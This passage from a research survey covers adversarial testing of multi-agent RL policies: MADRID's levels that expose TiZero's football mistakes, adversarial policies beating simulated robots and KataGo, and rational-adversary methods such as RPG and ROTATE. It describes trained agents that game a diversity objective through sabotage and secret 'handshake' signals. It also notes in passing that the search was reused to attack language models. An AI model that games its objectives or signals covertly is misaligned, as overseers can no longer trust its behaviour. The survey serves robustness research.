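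The only difference between MADRID and the targeted baseline is that MADRID mutates stored levels. Both keep the highest estimates, so they benefit similarly from luck, which makes this the more informative comparison. The two performed about equally early on, when random draws still improved many cells. MADRID then pulled ahead and finished with a higher average regret over the whole archive. Mutation therefore helps, but for quick results a tester could start with random draws and an archive, which are much simpler to program.

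Neither baseline tests the other design choices. Searching for defeats instead of regret would have shown how many hopeless positions using regret excludes, and searching with a single reference policy would have shown whether using 51 was worth the extra computation.

### How severe the failures were

The reference policies did better than TiZero on about 90% of the levels in MADRID's archive and scored against it about 70% of the time. Most of the other runs ended without a goal, which Samvelyan attributes to chance in the simulator. The 13-second limit probably contributed too, since a team that starts with the ball near its own goal has little time to reach the other end. Neither account of the experiment reports new runs of the final levels, so both percentages may be somewhat too high.

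Later copies of TiZero, used as reference policies, exposed more severe faults than early ones. The target was always the same, so this doesn't mean that TiZero got worse as it trained. A stronger reference policy can take advantage of more positions, so late copies are a better choice for a tester with a limited budget.

In the archive for one late copy, MADRID found levels with high regret all over the pitch. Regret tended to be highest in levels with the ball near the goal that the reference policy was attacking. Only goals count towards regret, so a bad pass in midfield adds no regret unless somebody scores within 13 seconds. The pattern therefore doesn't necessarily mean that TiZero plays worst near that goal.

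### Eleven kinds of mistake

The table groups the eleven kinds of mistake that Samvelyan and colleagues identified.

| Area | What TiZero does | What the reference policy does |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and direction | Passes to a teammate who is clearly offside | Keeps the ball, runs at the goal and scores |
| | Shoots into its own goal | Counterattacks and often scores |
| Shooting | Shoots from a narrow angle | Moves towards the centre first |
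| | Shoots while sprinting, and the goalkeeper blocks the ball | Stops sprinting before it shoots |
| | Hesitates until the goalkeeper or a defender takes the ball | Shoots at once |
| | Runs away from a loose ball that it could reach before the goalkeeper | Gets to the ball first and scores |
| Passing | Shoots when a teammate is better placed | Passes to that teammate, who scores |
| Defence | Fails to stop a slow opponent with the ball | Is that opponent, and walks past three defenders to score |
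| | Takes a poor line and leaves the striker room to shoot | Closes the striker down |
| Movement | Runs up and down with the ball in an endless loop | Attacks the goal |
| | Sends the whole team back to defend while the ball is near the other goal | Moves its attacker into a better position and scores |

Hesitation before shooting was the most common mistake that the built-in bots exposed. More surprisingly, TiZero sometimes shoots when a teammate has a better chance, even though in full matches it passed far more often than the hard bot and had over six times as many assists. Lin and colleagues had cited those averages as evidence of teamwork, but those averages could not have revealed this fault because they don't count the passes a team should have made.

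The table also suggests that most of these mistakes come from unfamiliar positions or weaknesses in TiZero's play. Only the slow dribbler shows TiZero failing against another policy. In the other ten kinds, TiZero makes the mistake against a copy of itself, its most familiar opponent, and the reference policy succeeds in its place, so an unfamiliar opponent can't explain those mistakes.

### Bad habits and strange positions

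The constant sprinting behind two of the eleven mistakes is TiZero's most convincing fault, because it doesn't depend on where the players start. It may also do harm that these tests can't detect. Baghi, Sjölund and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Sample Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Simulated Football Games*, note that sprinting affects how tired a player gets, which matters much more over five minutes than over 13 seconds.

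The poor choices in front of goal are probably real weaknesses too, because attackers often get the ball at an angle or have a teammate in a better position, and TiZero's training began with the ball close to the opponent's goal. Too little exploration may be part of the cause. When Baghi and colleagues retrained a modified TiZero for a few days with an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states, it shot more accurately than the original method. They didn't test the fully trained TiZero, however, so this doesn't show that the same change would fix it.

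The offside passes are harder to interpret. Samvelyan and colleagues conclude that TiZero lacks a deep understanding of the rules, but pictures in the appendix to *TiZero* (2023) show the team using the offside rule well. Its defenders move up in a line to catch an opponent offside, and a forward times a run to stay onside. TiZero's input also includes markers for teammates who may be offside.

Random placement could reconcile these observations. A player is in an offside position when it is in the opponent's half and closer to the goal line than both the ball and the second-last opponent, who is usually the last outfield defender. If ten attackers, ten defenders and the ball all land at random along the pitch, the chance that an attacker is closest to the defenders' goal is 10/21. About 48% of random levels therefore begin with at least one attacker already offside, whereas no player is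 offside at kick-off. A team that has learned to time its runs may seldom see a teammate far beyond the defence, so it may never have learned what to do with the ball when that happens.

The reference policies avoided the offside pass from the same positions, so the mistake was avoidable. That doesn't prove they handle the offside rule better. In the published example, the reference policy runs straight at the goal, and a policy that mostly dribbles will avoid offside passes even if it doesn't use its teammates' positions.

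Strange positions are an even more likely cause of the endless loop and the retreat of the whole team. The players run up and down much as the Overcooked agents kept picking up and putting down the same onion once they had left familiar states. The retreat seems to be a sensible tactic used at the wrong time. According to the appendix, TiZero responds to an attack in ordinary matches by using most of the team to defend and leaving one forward up the pitch. When players are scattered at random, the network may respond the same way even though the ball is at the other end.

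The own goals could belong here too. The appendix shows TiZero clearing the ball with a long pass when opponents press near its goal, so it can respond correctly in at least some of these situations.

The levels also differ from situations in a match in ways that a picture of the pitch doesn't show. They specify positions but not speeds, so play can't begin with a pass in the air or a defender already running back. TiZero's network has a memory of earlier play, which is presumably empty when a level starts. In a match, when a striker has the ball near the goal, that memory usually includes the play that led up to it.

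During training, Lin and colleagues often had all players act at random for a while before collecting data, so that matches would not all start from the same state. But taking random steps from an ordinary formation still leaves players less disordered than placing them anywhere on the pitch.

The experiment shows that TiZero can make these eleven mistakes, but Samvelyan and colleagues don't report how often it makes them in full matches. Playing several hundred matches and counting each mistake would measure this directly. If TiZero regularly passes to offside teammates in those matches, the fault matters whatever its cause, but if it never does, the fault matters only to someone who expects the policy to cope with any position.

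### One team in one game

The list of eleven doesn't show how often each fault occurs either. Samvelyan and colleagues sorted the levels by eye, and other viewers might divide them differently, since hesitating before a shot and running away from a loose ball could count as one fault or two. The researchers also looked only at the levels with the highest regret, so the list could omit a small mistake that TiZero makes in every match.

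All the results concern one policy from one training run. Fictitious cross-play, another training method for the same game, has produced teams that win over 94% of their matches. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this method trains a second population of policies that play only against the main population, while the main population plays against both. Running MADRID on such a team would help show which of the eleven mistakes are peculiar to TiZero.

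No replication of the football experiment appears to have been published by December 2026. One obstacle is that TiZero's developers had released only trained models and evaluation scripts, as Song and colleagues wrote in 2023. Samvelyan and colleagues thank one of those developers, Shiyu Huang, for the saved copies they used as reference policies. A replication could instead use the policies that Song and colleagues published, which vary in playing style and would be more independent of TiZero's training. Later work has mostly cited MADRID without rerunning it. For example, Anne and colleagues list it among the methods that search only one side of a contest, and their own experiments use other games.

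Samvelyan and colleagues left it to future work to retrain TiZero on the levels they found, and the football chapter of Samvelyan's thesis reports no such retraining. The method has been reused mainly on language models, where Samvelyan reports that fine-tuning on the prompts the search found made the models more resistant to new attacks.

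## What does an opponent trained to beat the policy reveal?

The football search used existing reference policies that never adapted to TiZero, and it could change only the positions they played from. A tester can instead leave the starting position alone and train a new co-player solely to beat the target policy. This co-player, called an adversarial policy, follows the ordinary rules and affects what the target observes only through its own moves.

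Angliss and colleagues trained new opponents to beat their Pokémon agents, and each opponent ended up winning about 100% of its games. But we can't tell from the win rate alone whether an opponent found a fault in the target or just became the better player.

### Training against a frozen target

A frozen target doesn't change, so its opponent can treat it as part of the environment, like gravity or friction. Let $\mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a, b)$ be the probability of reaching state $s'$ from state $s$ when the opponent takes action $a$ and the target takes action $b$. The opponent then faces

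$$\mathcal{T}_T(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{b} \pi_T(b \mid s)\, \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a, b),$$

which averages over the target's possible actions according to how likely it is to take them. This is a single-agent problem, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can be used on it. A perfect solution would be a best response to the target.

Training an opponent doesn't require the target's weights, because playing against the target produces all the data. It also doesn't require a simulator that can start from arbitrary positions, as a search over levels does. But learning to win takes a full training run, whereas MADRID scores a level with eight short runs. A search over levels returns positions in which the target soon makes a mistake, while a trained opponent has to bring such a position about from an ordinary start against a target that is playing to win.

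### Robots that win lying down

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained adversaries to beat policies controlling simulated robots in four two-player games. In one, a humanoid runner has to cross a line and a humanoid blocker has to stop it. The others were a penalty shoot-out and two kinds of sumo wrestling, one between humanoids and one between four-legged robots. The target policies had trained by self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Each adversary trained for only 20 million, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. It received a reward for winning and a penalty for losing or drawing, with no guidance on how to win.

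In the running game, the normal blocker won 47% of the time and the adversary won 86%, although it never stood up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues replaced the part of the runner's input that describes the adversary's body with fixed values from a typical starting pose, so the runner could no longer see what the adversary was doing. They did not change the adversary.

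| Blocker | Wins against a runner that sees it | Wins against a runner that can't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | At most 1% |

The runner did worse when it could not see a normal blocker, as expected, but it won 99% of the time when it could not see the adversary. If the adversary had won by getting in the way, hiding it from the runner would not have helped. The runner must therefore have fallen because of how its network responded to what it saw. Its observations were accurate and it controlled its own actions, so this was a bad decision rather than a sensor fault. The pattern was clearest in the running game, but Gleave and colleagues saw a similar trend in the other games.

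The masking test doesn't show what about these poses disrupts the network. In the running game, unfamiliarity alone can't explain the disruption, because opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time, even though random movement produced almost as much unusual activity in the target's network as the adversary did. Training had evidently found particular poses that made the target fail. In the penalty shoot-out, though, random and limp opponents won 30% to 50% of the games in some match-ups, so a tester could have found much of that weakness without training an opponent.

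The attack worked less well when the adversary had to stay upright. In humanoid sumo, where a fall loses the match, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One target fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other targets, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less than the best normal opponents did. The attack also did poorly in the four-legged version of sumo. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the adversary has less to manipulate there, because the target's input includes only 15 numbers for a four-legged opponent's joints, compared with 24 for a humanoid's. That is plausible, but a four-legged target may also be harder to unbalance.

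These weaker results don't prove that the targets were sound. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, attacked targets in the same four games with an adversary that had an extra source of information. A second network learned to imitate the target, and the adversary used it to anticipate the target's moves. This adversary won or drew significantly more often than those from earlier methods. (Some of the difference may be draws, which Gleave and colleagues had penalised like losses.)

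### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

The robot policies were well below human level, so better training might have removed their faults. Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. The game ends when both players pass in succession, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

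KataGo combines a neural network with look-ahead search. Its strength depends on the number of visits, which is roughly how many positions it examines per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that it plays like a weak professional without search and is superhuman beyond 128 visits.

Their adversary also searched ahead, with 600 visits per move. Whenever its search reached KataGo's turn, it sampled a move from a copy of KataGo's network, which requires query access to the network but not its weights. An untrained player would lose almost every game to the full KataGo, so training began against an early, weak version. Each time its win rate passed a threshold, first 50% and later 75%, the adversary moved on to a stronger version or one with more search, up to 131,072 visits.

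The first attack to emerge exploited the way a game ends. The adversary secured one corner and left stray stones in the areas that KataGo controlled. KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, and KataGo passed. The adversary passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer rules that KataGo trained with, the stray stones cancelled its points in those areas, so it lost. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but failed once KataGo searched with 32 visits.

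Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and trained a new adversary, which gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo's network predicts a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attack also works on KataGo without this restriction.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
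|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but at 10 million visits a single move takes over an hour on high-end home hardware. If a win counts +1 and a loss −1, the adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits means KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.973 − 0.027 ≈ 0.95, close to the maximum of 1. At this search level, KataGo still plays far better than any human in ordinary games.

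The adversary lost to human amateurs, so it had not become a strong Go player. The fault it exploited was also not an accident of KataGo's training run. Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, even though its search still predicted KataGo's moves rather than theirs.

Those low win rates greatly understated the problem. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games and then used it without computer help. The expert beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The strategy still worked when the bot began with nine extra stones, an enormous head start. Other players have since reproduced it against several programs, including ELF OpenGo. The trained adversary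 had fitted its play closely to KataGo, whereas a person could adapt the same idea to a new opponent. (KataGo's developers have since trained it on such positions, but a retrained adversary could still beat it.)

Some faults are easy to find without training an opponent. An earlier KataGo network, playing without search, lost every game to an opponent that placed stones at random. Trying a few simple opponents like this takes almost no effort, so it makes sense to do it first.

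### Why a failed attack proves little

A trained opponent is in effect a reference policy made for one target, and like MADRID's reference policies, it may be weaker than the best response. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) calls it an approximate best response and uses its score instead of the exact best response's to calculate exploitability. This gives a lower bound, and the target's true exploitability may be much higher.

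Their method combines learning with look-ahead search, much as the attack on KataGo does. They first tested it in small card and pursuit games, where a computer can work out the exact best response. Against policies that were close to equilibrium but still beatable, the trained opponents earned between 94.9% and 99.9% of what the exact best response would have.

No such check is possible in Go. Timbers and colleagues attacked two versions of AlphaZero, a program that had learned by self-play, and won about 20% of games against one and 40% against the other. They then trained the attacker in stages, first against AlphaZero with a single step of search and finally against AlphaZero with the full 800 steps. This raised the win rate to around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the published curves differently, as 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at full search. On either reading, the first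 attack greatly understated how often AlphaZero could be beaten.

This casts doubt on a comparison that Timbers and colleagues make. The version that lost 40% of games to the first attack won about 77% of direct matches against the version that lost 20%. They conclude that the weaker version was less exploitable, and that choosing by direct matches alone could mean deploying the more vulnerable program. The general warning is sound, but 20% and 40% are only lower bounds from a poor attack, so they don't establish which version is more exploitable.

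An attack can also fail outright. An opponent that loses every game gets the same reward whatever it does, so it can't learn which moves were less bad. The tester then sees the same result as if the target policy had no faults.

How long an attack takes to succeed is also useful evidence, because the final score alone can hide differences between policies. In a small poker game, Timbers and colleagues compared a policy that always folds with one produced by a few rounds of an equilibrium-finding algorithm. Their exact exploitabilities were almost equal, at 1 and 1.01, but learning to exploit the second policy was harder.

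### Attackers that take no side

An attacker can be a bystander rather than the target's opponent. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained bystanders to make target policies fail in StarCraft II battles and in a driving simulator. The StarCraft bystanders could affect the battle only through their presence and movement. All other policies stayed frozen.

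In a zero-sum game, the attacker's reward is the negative of the target's. A bystander usually doesn't know the target's reward and sees only part of the scene, so Peng and colleagues based the attackers' reward on two common causes of failure, damage to the target and delay in its task. A separate network learned to estimate the reward for each step from what the attackers could observe, so that the estimates for an episode added up to a score for its final outcome. In a StarCraft battle with eight soldiers on each side, this method lowered the target's win rate by about 80 percentage points, compared with about 20 for a conventional reward, so testing with the conventional reward alone would have made the target look much safer.

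| Task | Target's win rate without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, one soldier per side | 100% | 4% |
| StarCraft, one large unit against 30 small ones | 100% | 10% |
| StarCraft, eight soldiers per side | 95% | 8% |
| StarCraft, ten mixed units per side | 96% | 0% |
| Highway, three target cars | 100% | 12% |
| Intersection, one target car | 72% | 28% |

Unfamiliar behaviour could explain part of the drop in StarCraft, because the targets had trained with bystanders that moved at random. These results are also weaker evidence of bad decisions than KataGo's losses. A Go program that keeps losing must have a fault, because an equilibrium policy would at least break even. Gleave and colleagues chose zero-sum games because this guarantee doesn't hold in driving, where even the optimal policy may be exploitable.

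At the intersection, three attacking cars faced one target car, and they may have been able to block any driver. A tester could check this by sending a reference policy through the same traffic. If the reference policy got through much more often than the target, the target's failures were avoidable.

### One learned attack or an archive of levels

Neither method always takes less computing. The attack on KataGo took about 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of the computing that went into KataGo, while the passing trick took 20 GPU-days. The full football search took roughly 1,300 GPU-days if each reference policy and seed needed its own run. An adversary for a simulated robot needed eight hours and no GPU.

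A learned attack gives better evidence that a failure can happen in a real match. Some of TiZero's mistakes began with players scattered in ways that a match might never produce. KataGo's losses began from an ordinary start and followed from legal moves, so a strange starting position can't explain them. Showing that the starting position was winnable also didn't require a reference policy.

An archive gives better evidence than a trained adversary about how many different faults a policy has, because an adversary that already wins nearly every game gets little reward for finding a second weakness. The ring strategy appeared only after Wang and colleagues had blocked the passing trick, so a tester who stopped at the first success would have missed the more serious fault. MADRID stored levels from all over the pitch, which let Samvelyan and colleagues identify eleven kinds of mistake. But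 its reference policies couldn't learn to lead TiZero into mistakes, and only one of the eleven kinds was a failure to cope with another policy's style of play.

A developer deciding whether a policy is safe to expose to hostile players therefore needs a trained opponent, while one looking for a list of things to fix gets more from an archive. A developer can combine the two by giving the trained opponent its own row in the archive as another reference policy. The search would then look for the starting positions from which the opponent's strategy works best.

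## How can a cooperative policy be attacked without mere sabotage?

An opponent trained to beat a Go policy does so by playing the game. In a cooperative game, both players share one reward, so a co-player trained to lower the target's score can just stop cooperating. In Overcooked, one such adversary learned to block the plate dispenser, and the pair delivered no soup. The target policy scored zero, but any other policy would have too, so the result is useless as a test.

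Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this self-sabotage, because the adversary acts against its own incentive in the game. They illustrate it with a small cooperative game. The target picks a row, the adversary picks a column, and both receive the number in the cell. These payoffs reproduce the behaviour they describe:

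| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An adversary that minimises the target's reward always picks E. Every target then scores −1, so a tester can't tell good targets from bad ones. Retraining against this adversary doesn't help, since A and B do equally badly against E.

### A best response to somebody

Lauffer and colleagues add a rationality constraint. The adversary can pursue any goal, but its policy has to be a best response to at least one possible partner. For an adversary $\pi_A$ that attacks a target $\pi_T$, the problem becomes

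$$\min_{\pi_A} U_T(\pi_T, \pi_A) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_A \in \text{BR}(\pi') \text{ for some } \pi',$$

where $U_T$ is the target's value and $\text{BR}(\pi')$ is the set of best responses to partner $\pi'$. This partner is hypothetical and can be quite unlike the target.

In the small game, C is the best response to a partner who plays A, and D is the best response to one who plays B. E is never a best response. If the target always plays A, the adversary therefore picks D and the target scores 0. This failure is useful because the target could have scored 1 with the same partner by playing B.

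If the target plays A with probability $p$, it scores $p$ against C and $1-p$ against D, and the adversary picks the column with the lower score. The target's guaranteed score is therefore $\min(p, 1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 0.5$. At that point it expects 0.5 against either column or any mixture of the two. With a partner who always plays C, however, it would score 1 by always playing A.

In a zero-sum game, the constraint changes nothing. The adversary's reward $U_A$ is then the negative of the target's, so

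$$\arg\max_{\pi_A} U_A(\pi_T, \pi_A) = \arg\min_{\pi_A} U_T(\pi_T, \pi_A).$$

The policy that hurts the target most is a best response to the target itself, so it satisfies the constraint with $\pi' = \pi_T$.

### Rational policy gradient

Checking every candidate adversary against every possible partner would be infeasible. Lauffer and colleagues' algorithm, rational policy gradient (RPG), instead trains two networks. The adversary, which they call a base agent, learns to score well with a helper called the manipulator. The manipulator is trained to play in ways that teach the adversary habits that hurt the target. After training, the tester discards the manipulator and keeps the adversary.

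One round of an attack on a frozen target goes as follows:

1. Copy the adversary.
2. Let the copy play with the manipulator and take one or more learning steps towards a higher score with it. These are the lookahead steps.
3. Let the updated copy play with the target and record the target's score.
4. Work out how a small change to the manipulator would have changed the copy's learning, and through it the target's score. Adjust the manipulator to lower that score.
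5. Let the real adversary take one ordinary learning step with the manipulator.

Write $\theta_A$, $\theta_M$ and $\theta_T$ for the weights of the adversary, manipulator and target. With a single lookahead step, the updates in steps 2 and 4 are

$$\theta_A' = \theta_A + \alpha \nabla_{\theta_A} U_A(\theta_A, \theta_M), \qquad \theta_M \leftarrow \theta_M - \beta \nabla_{\theta_M} U_T(\theta_T, \theta_A'),$$

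where α and β are step sizes. The manipulator never plays with the target. It affects the target's score only because $\theta_A'$ depends on $\theta_M$, so its gradient has to pass through the adversary's learning step.

In the small game, suppose the target always plays A, the adversary plays C with probability $q$ and otherwise D, and the manipulator plays A with probability $m$. The adversary's expected reward with the manipulator is $mq + (1-m)(1-q)$, which changes with $q$ at a rate of $2m - 1$. The adversary learns to play C if $m$ is above 0.5 and D if it is below. The target's score is $q$, so the manipulator lowers $m$ below 0.5 so that the adversary learns D. It can't get the adversary to learn E, because E earns −1 whatever the manipulator does.

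In larger games, the adversary can reach states with the target that it never saw when playing with the manipulator. The manipulator could exploit this by keeping the adversary's training so narrow that it blunders with the target. To prevent this, RPG also trains the adversary a little with the target, a technique called partner-play regularisation. In Overcooked, this term had a weight of 0.1. If the weight is too large, the adversary learns to cooperate with the target and the manipulator loses its influence.

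Lauffer and colleagues found that adding manipulators made training a population of policies about three times slower. Gradients that pass through a learning step vary a lot between samples, so the method needs large batches. There is also no proof that training converges to a rational adversary.

### What the attacks found

Lauffer and colleagues trained a policy by self-play in Cramped Room, a small Overcooked kitchen, where it scored 240 with itself, or twelve soups per game. With their rational adversary, the score fell to 4.6, less than one soup every four games. The target policy relied on both players circling each other clockwise. The adversary went counterclockwise, and each player waited for the other to move out of the way.

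Going counterclockwise is a reasonable way to use a kitchen, so this is a real fault. Ordinary cross-play can easily miss it. Gessler and colleagues' self-play agents lost only 2 points in cross-play in this kitchen, presumably because they had all settled on compatible routes.

A second version of the attack maximises regret instead of minimising the target's score. It adds an antagonist, a policy that learns to cooperate with the adversary, and the manipulator tries to maximise

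$$U_T(\text{antagonist}, \text{adversary}) - U_T(\text{target}, \text{adversary}).$$

The antagonist serves as a reference policy, as in PAIRED.

Lauffer and colleagues compared the attacks in a coin game. Two players collect red and green coins on a grid and then meet. The game draws one coin from each player's collection, and both earn 1 point if the colours match. In this version, neither player can see where the other is. The table gives the scores of targets trained with four different methods.

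| How the target trained | Score at the end of training | Unconstrained attack | Rational attack, minimising score | Rational attack, maximising regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Against a rational score-minimising adversary | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against a rational regret-maximising adversary | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| PAIRED without the rationality constraint | 0.13 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

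The unconstrained adversary collected no coins, so every target scored zero. The self-play policy scored 0.96 under the score-minimising attack, and a tester who used only that attack would have called the policy robust. But the regret-based attack found a partner with whom it scored 0.16. That partner was also trained to be rational, so the lowest score a rational partner can cause should be 0.16 or less, and the score-minimising attack failed to find it. Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that the score-minimising attack finds weaknesses inconsistently.

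Training against rational adversaries helped. The policy in the third row scored 0.84 under the attack that reduced the self-play policy's score to 0.16. However, it had trained against the same kind of adversary that later tested it, so it may do less well against other attacks. The table leaves out the unconstrained version of the second row's method. Its adversary sabotaged every game during training, and the resulting policy scored zero throughout.

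### Diversity that was really sabotage

Sabotage is also a problem for adversarial diversity, a popular way to produce varied test partners. This method trains several policies to score well with themselves and badly with each other, on the assumption that a low cross-play score means they use different conventions. Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* that policies could meet this goal without having different conventions. The policies learned to detect an unfamiliar partner and then sabotaged the game by playing cards that didn't fit.

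Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, describe the same trick in Overcooked. At the start of a game, a player puts a plate in an odd place. A partner from the same training run picks it up, and the two cook as usual. If the plate stays where it is, this indicates an unfamiliar partner, and the player sabotages the game. Sarkar and colleagues call this signal a handshake.

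Both papers try to stop this by hiding the partner's identity. Cui and colleagues randomly switch the training partner at every turn and reinterpret the game so far as if the new partner had played it. This works in Hanabi because the hidden cards allow several explanations of the same moves. It doesn't work in games where everything is visible, so Sarkar and colleagues developed CoMeDi, which starts some training games with a random mixture of self-play and cross-play moves, then switches to self-play without warning. From that point the player is rewarded for cooperating, so it can no longer infer from an odd position that sabotage will be rewarded.

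Lauffer and colleagues give a game in which hiding the partner can't help:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The sensible way to get two different teams is to pair A with C and B with E. Each team scores 1, and both mixed pairings score 0. If the first team's column player switches from C to D, that team still scores 0.9, but the mixed pairing of B and D falls to −1. Adversarial diversity scores this switch higher, even with the low weight of 0.25 on cross-play that Lauffer and colleagues used, because the lower cross-play score adds 0.25 to the objective and the team's own lower score subtracts only 0.1. The players choose once and see nothing beforehand, so there is no handshake to prevent. The rationality constraint does exclude D, because D is worse than C whatever the partner does and so is never a best response.

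The same problem appeared in Cramped Room:

| Method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| Adversarial diversity with RPG | 240 | 240 |

The two low cross-play scores came from agents blocking the plate dispenser, so they are not evidence of great variety. In a version of the coin game where both players lost 0.1 points for every step that either spent in one corner, CoMeDi's policies learned to go there when they met each other, while RPG's stayed away.

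Lauffer and colleagues conclude from the score of 240 that Cramped Room has very little real diversity. This is doubtful, because their own attack found a counterclockwise partner in that kitchen with whom a self-play policy scored 4.6. A more likely explanation is that the RPG policies learned to accommodate each other, since partner-play gives them practice together.

This would also fit Lauffer and colleagues' results in other kitchens. In one where players must pass ingredients across a counter, two groups of self-play agents that differed only in how strongly training encouraged random actions could not work together at all. Agents trained using adversarial diversity with RPG worked nearly perfectly with all of them. On the project page, they call this their main method for training robust agents. In the coin game, however, the policy it produced scored only 0.25 under the regret-based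 attack, hardly better than ordinary self-play.

CoMeDi's partners can still be useful for training. In Sarkar and colleagues' user study, an Overcooked agent that had learned from them scored significantly higher with people than a self-play agent did.

### Is "rational for some partner" a fair standard?

Taken literally, the constraint is too weak to rule out the sabotage it was meant to exclude. In the coin game, every policy earns zero with a partner who collects no coins. Every policy is therefore a best response to that partner, including one that collects no coins itself. The constraint worked in the small game only because the target had no sabotaging move of its own.

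RPG avoids this in practice because its training is stricter than the definition. If the manipulator collects no coins, the adversary gets the same reward whatever it does, so it has no reason to learn to refuse. Partner-play also pushes the adversary towards cooperation. A tester could tighten the definition by requiring that the adversary can reach some minimum score with a suitable partner.

That still wouldn't rule out handshakes. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) points out that an adversary can be a best response to one partner from the start of the game and still sabotage play in any state that partner never visits. For example, it could cook perfectly with a partner who always picks up the plate, but sabotage the game when the target leaves the plate where it is.

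The standard is also too strong in one respect. A beginner who takes too long over every onion isn't a best response to any sensible partner, but a household robot will certainly meet beginners. Cui and colleagues note that such partners are easy to get from copies of a policy saved earlier in training, so a tester can cover them separately.

In some cases, whether a partner's behaviour counts as mere sabotage depends on where the target will be used. Wang and colleagues imagine a robot chef in a narrow kitchen that cooks well but stops for the rest of the game if its partner comes too close. Nobody can then finish a dish, just as if the robot had sabotaged the game. It might have learned the same behaviour because its designers put safety first or because an adversarial objective rewarded it for hurting the target. If the target will share a kitchen with such robots, a test that leaves them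 out is too easy.

### Competence in every state the target reaches

Wang and colleagues' own method, ROTATE, doesn't ask whether the adversary is optimal for anybody. It asks whether a good partner could still do well with the adversary from the states that come up in training. The method alternates between training a new adversary against the current agent and training the agent with all the adversaries so far. It measures regret from a state $s$ as

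$$\text{CR}(s) = V(s \mid \pi_A, \text{BR}(\pi_A)) - V(s \mid \pi_A, \pi_T),$$

which is how much better the adversary's best partner would do from there than the target does.

An adversary that maximises the target's regret can still commit sabotage. Suppose it can play X, which gives both players 5 points whatever the target does, or Y, which gives both 1 point if the target plays A and 0 if it plays B. X produces no regret because the target's choice doesn't affect the score. Y produces a regret of 1 whenever the target plays B, so the adversary plays Y, and both players score at least 4 points less than they would have under X.

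ROTATE therefore also rewards the adversary for doing well with its best partner. Its full objective is

$$2\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{mix}}[\text{CR}(s)] + \lambda_1 \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{XP}}[V(s \mid \pi_A, \text{BR}(\pi_A))] + \lambda_2 \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{SP}}[V(s \mid \pi_A, \text{BR}(\pi_A))].$$

XP stands for the states the adversary visits with the target and SP for those it visits with its best partner. "Mix" draws from both equally. To estimate the $\lambda_1$ term, ROTATE starts a game with the target and swaps in the best partner partway through. An adversary that has sabotaged the kitchen by then loses reward, because even the best partner can't recover.

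Wang and colleagues tested this in a five-round game where either player can end the game with a sabotage move. An adversary that maximised regret measured only from the start of the game was almost certain to sabotage in over a third of the 341 possible situations. Adding a reward for competence, also measured from the start, still left an average sabotage probability of 0.21, even with a weight of 5. When they measured both regret and competence in all visited states, a weight of 3 on the $\lambda_1$ term alone reduced the average sabotage probability to zero.

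The difference was less clear in larger games. In four of six tasks, adding the simpler reward for competence from the start closed part of the gap to the full method. Still, ROTATE's agents had the highest average score with unfamiliar partners in five of the six tasks, ahead of CoMeDi, PAIRED and four other methods. The exception was a kitchen where each player can make soup alone, so an agent trained with hostile partners did best.

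To check for handshakes, Wang and colleagues also replaced a growing share of the best partner's actions with random ones, a simple method that any tester could use. If the adversary needed a secret signal, its score would drop suddenly once the partner began to get the signal wrong. In one Overcooked kitchen, the average score instead fell gradually, from 140.6 with no random actions to 116.8 with 40% and 16.3 with 100%.

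ROTATE's estimates depend on how well it trains the best partner, which it does from scratch in every iteration. Wang and colleagues trained new partners for five adversaries in that kitchen, with twice the budget. One new partner scored 23.4 points more than the original, and another scored 29.1 points less. These errors are large compared with the regret that each adversary caused there, which peaked at 25 to 50 points.

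### Choosing from a fixed set of partners

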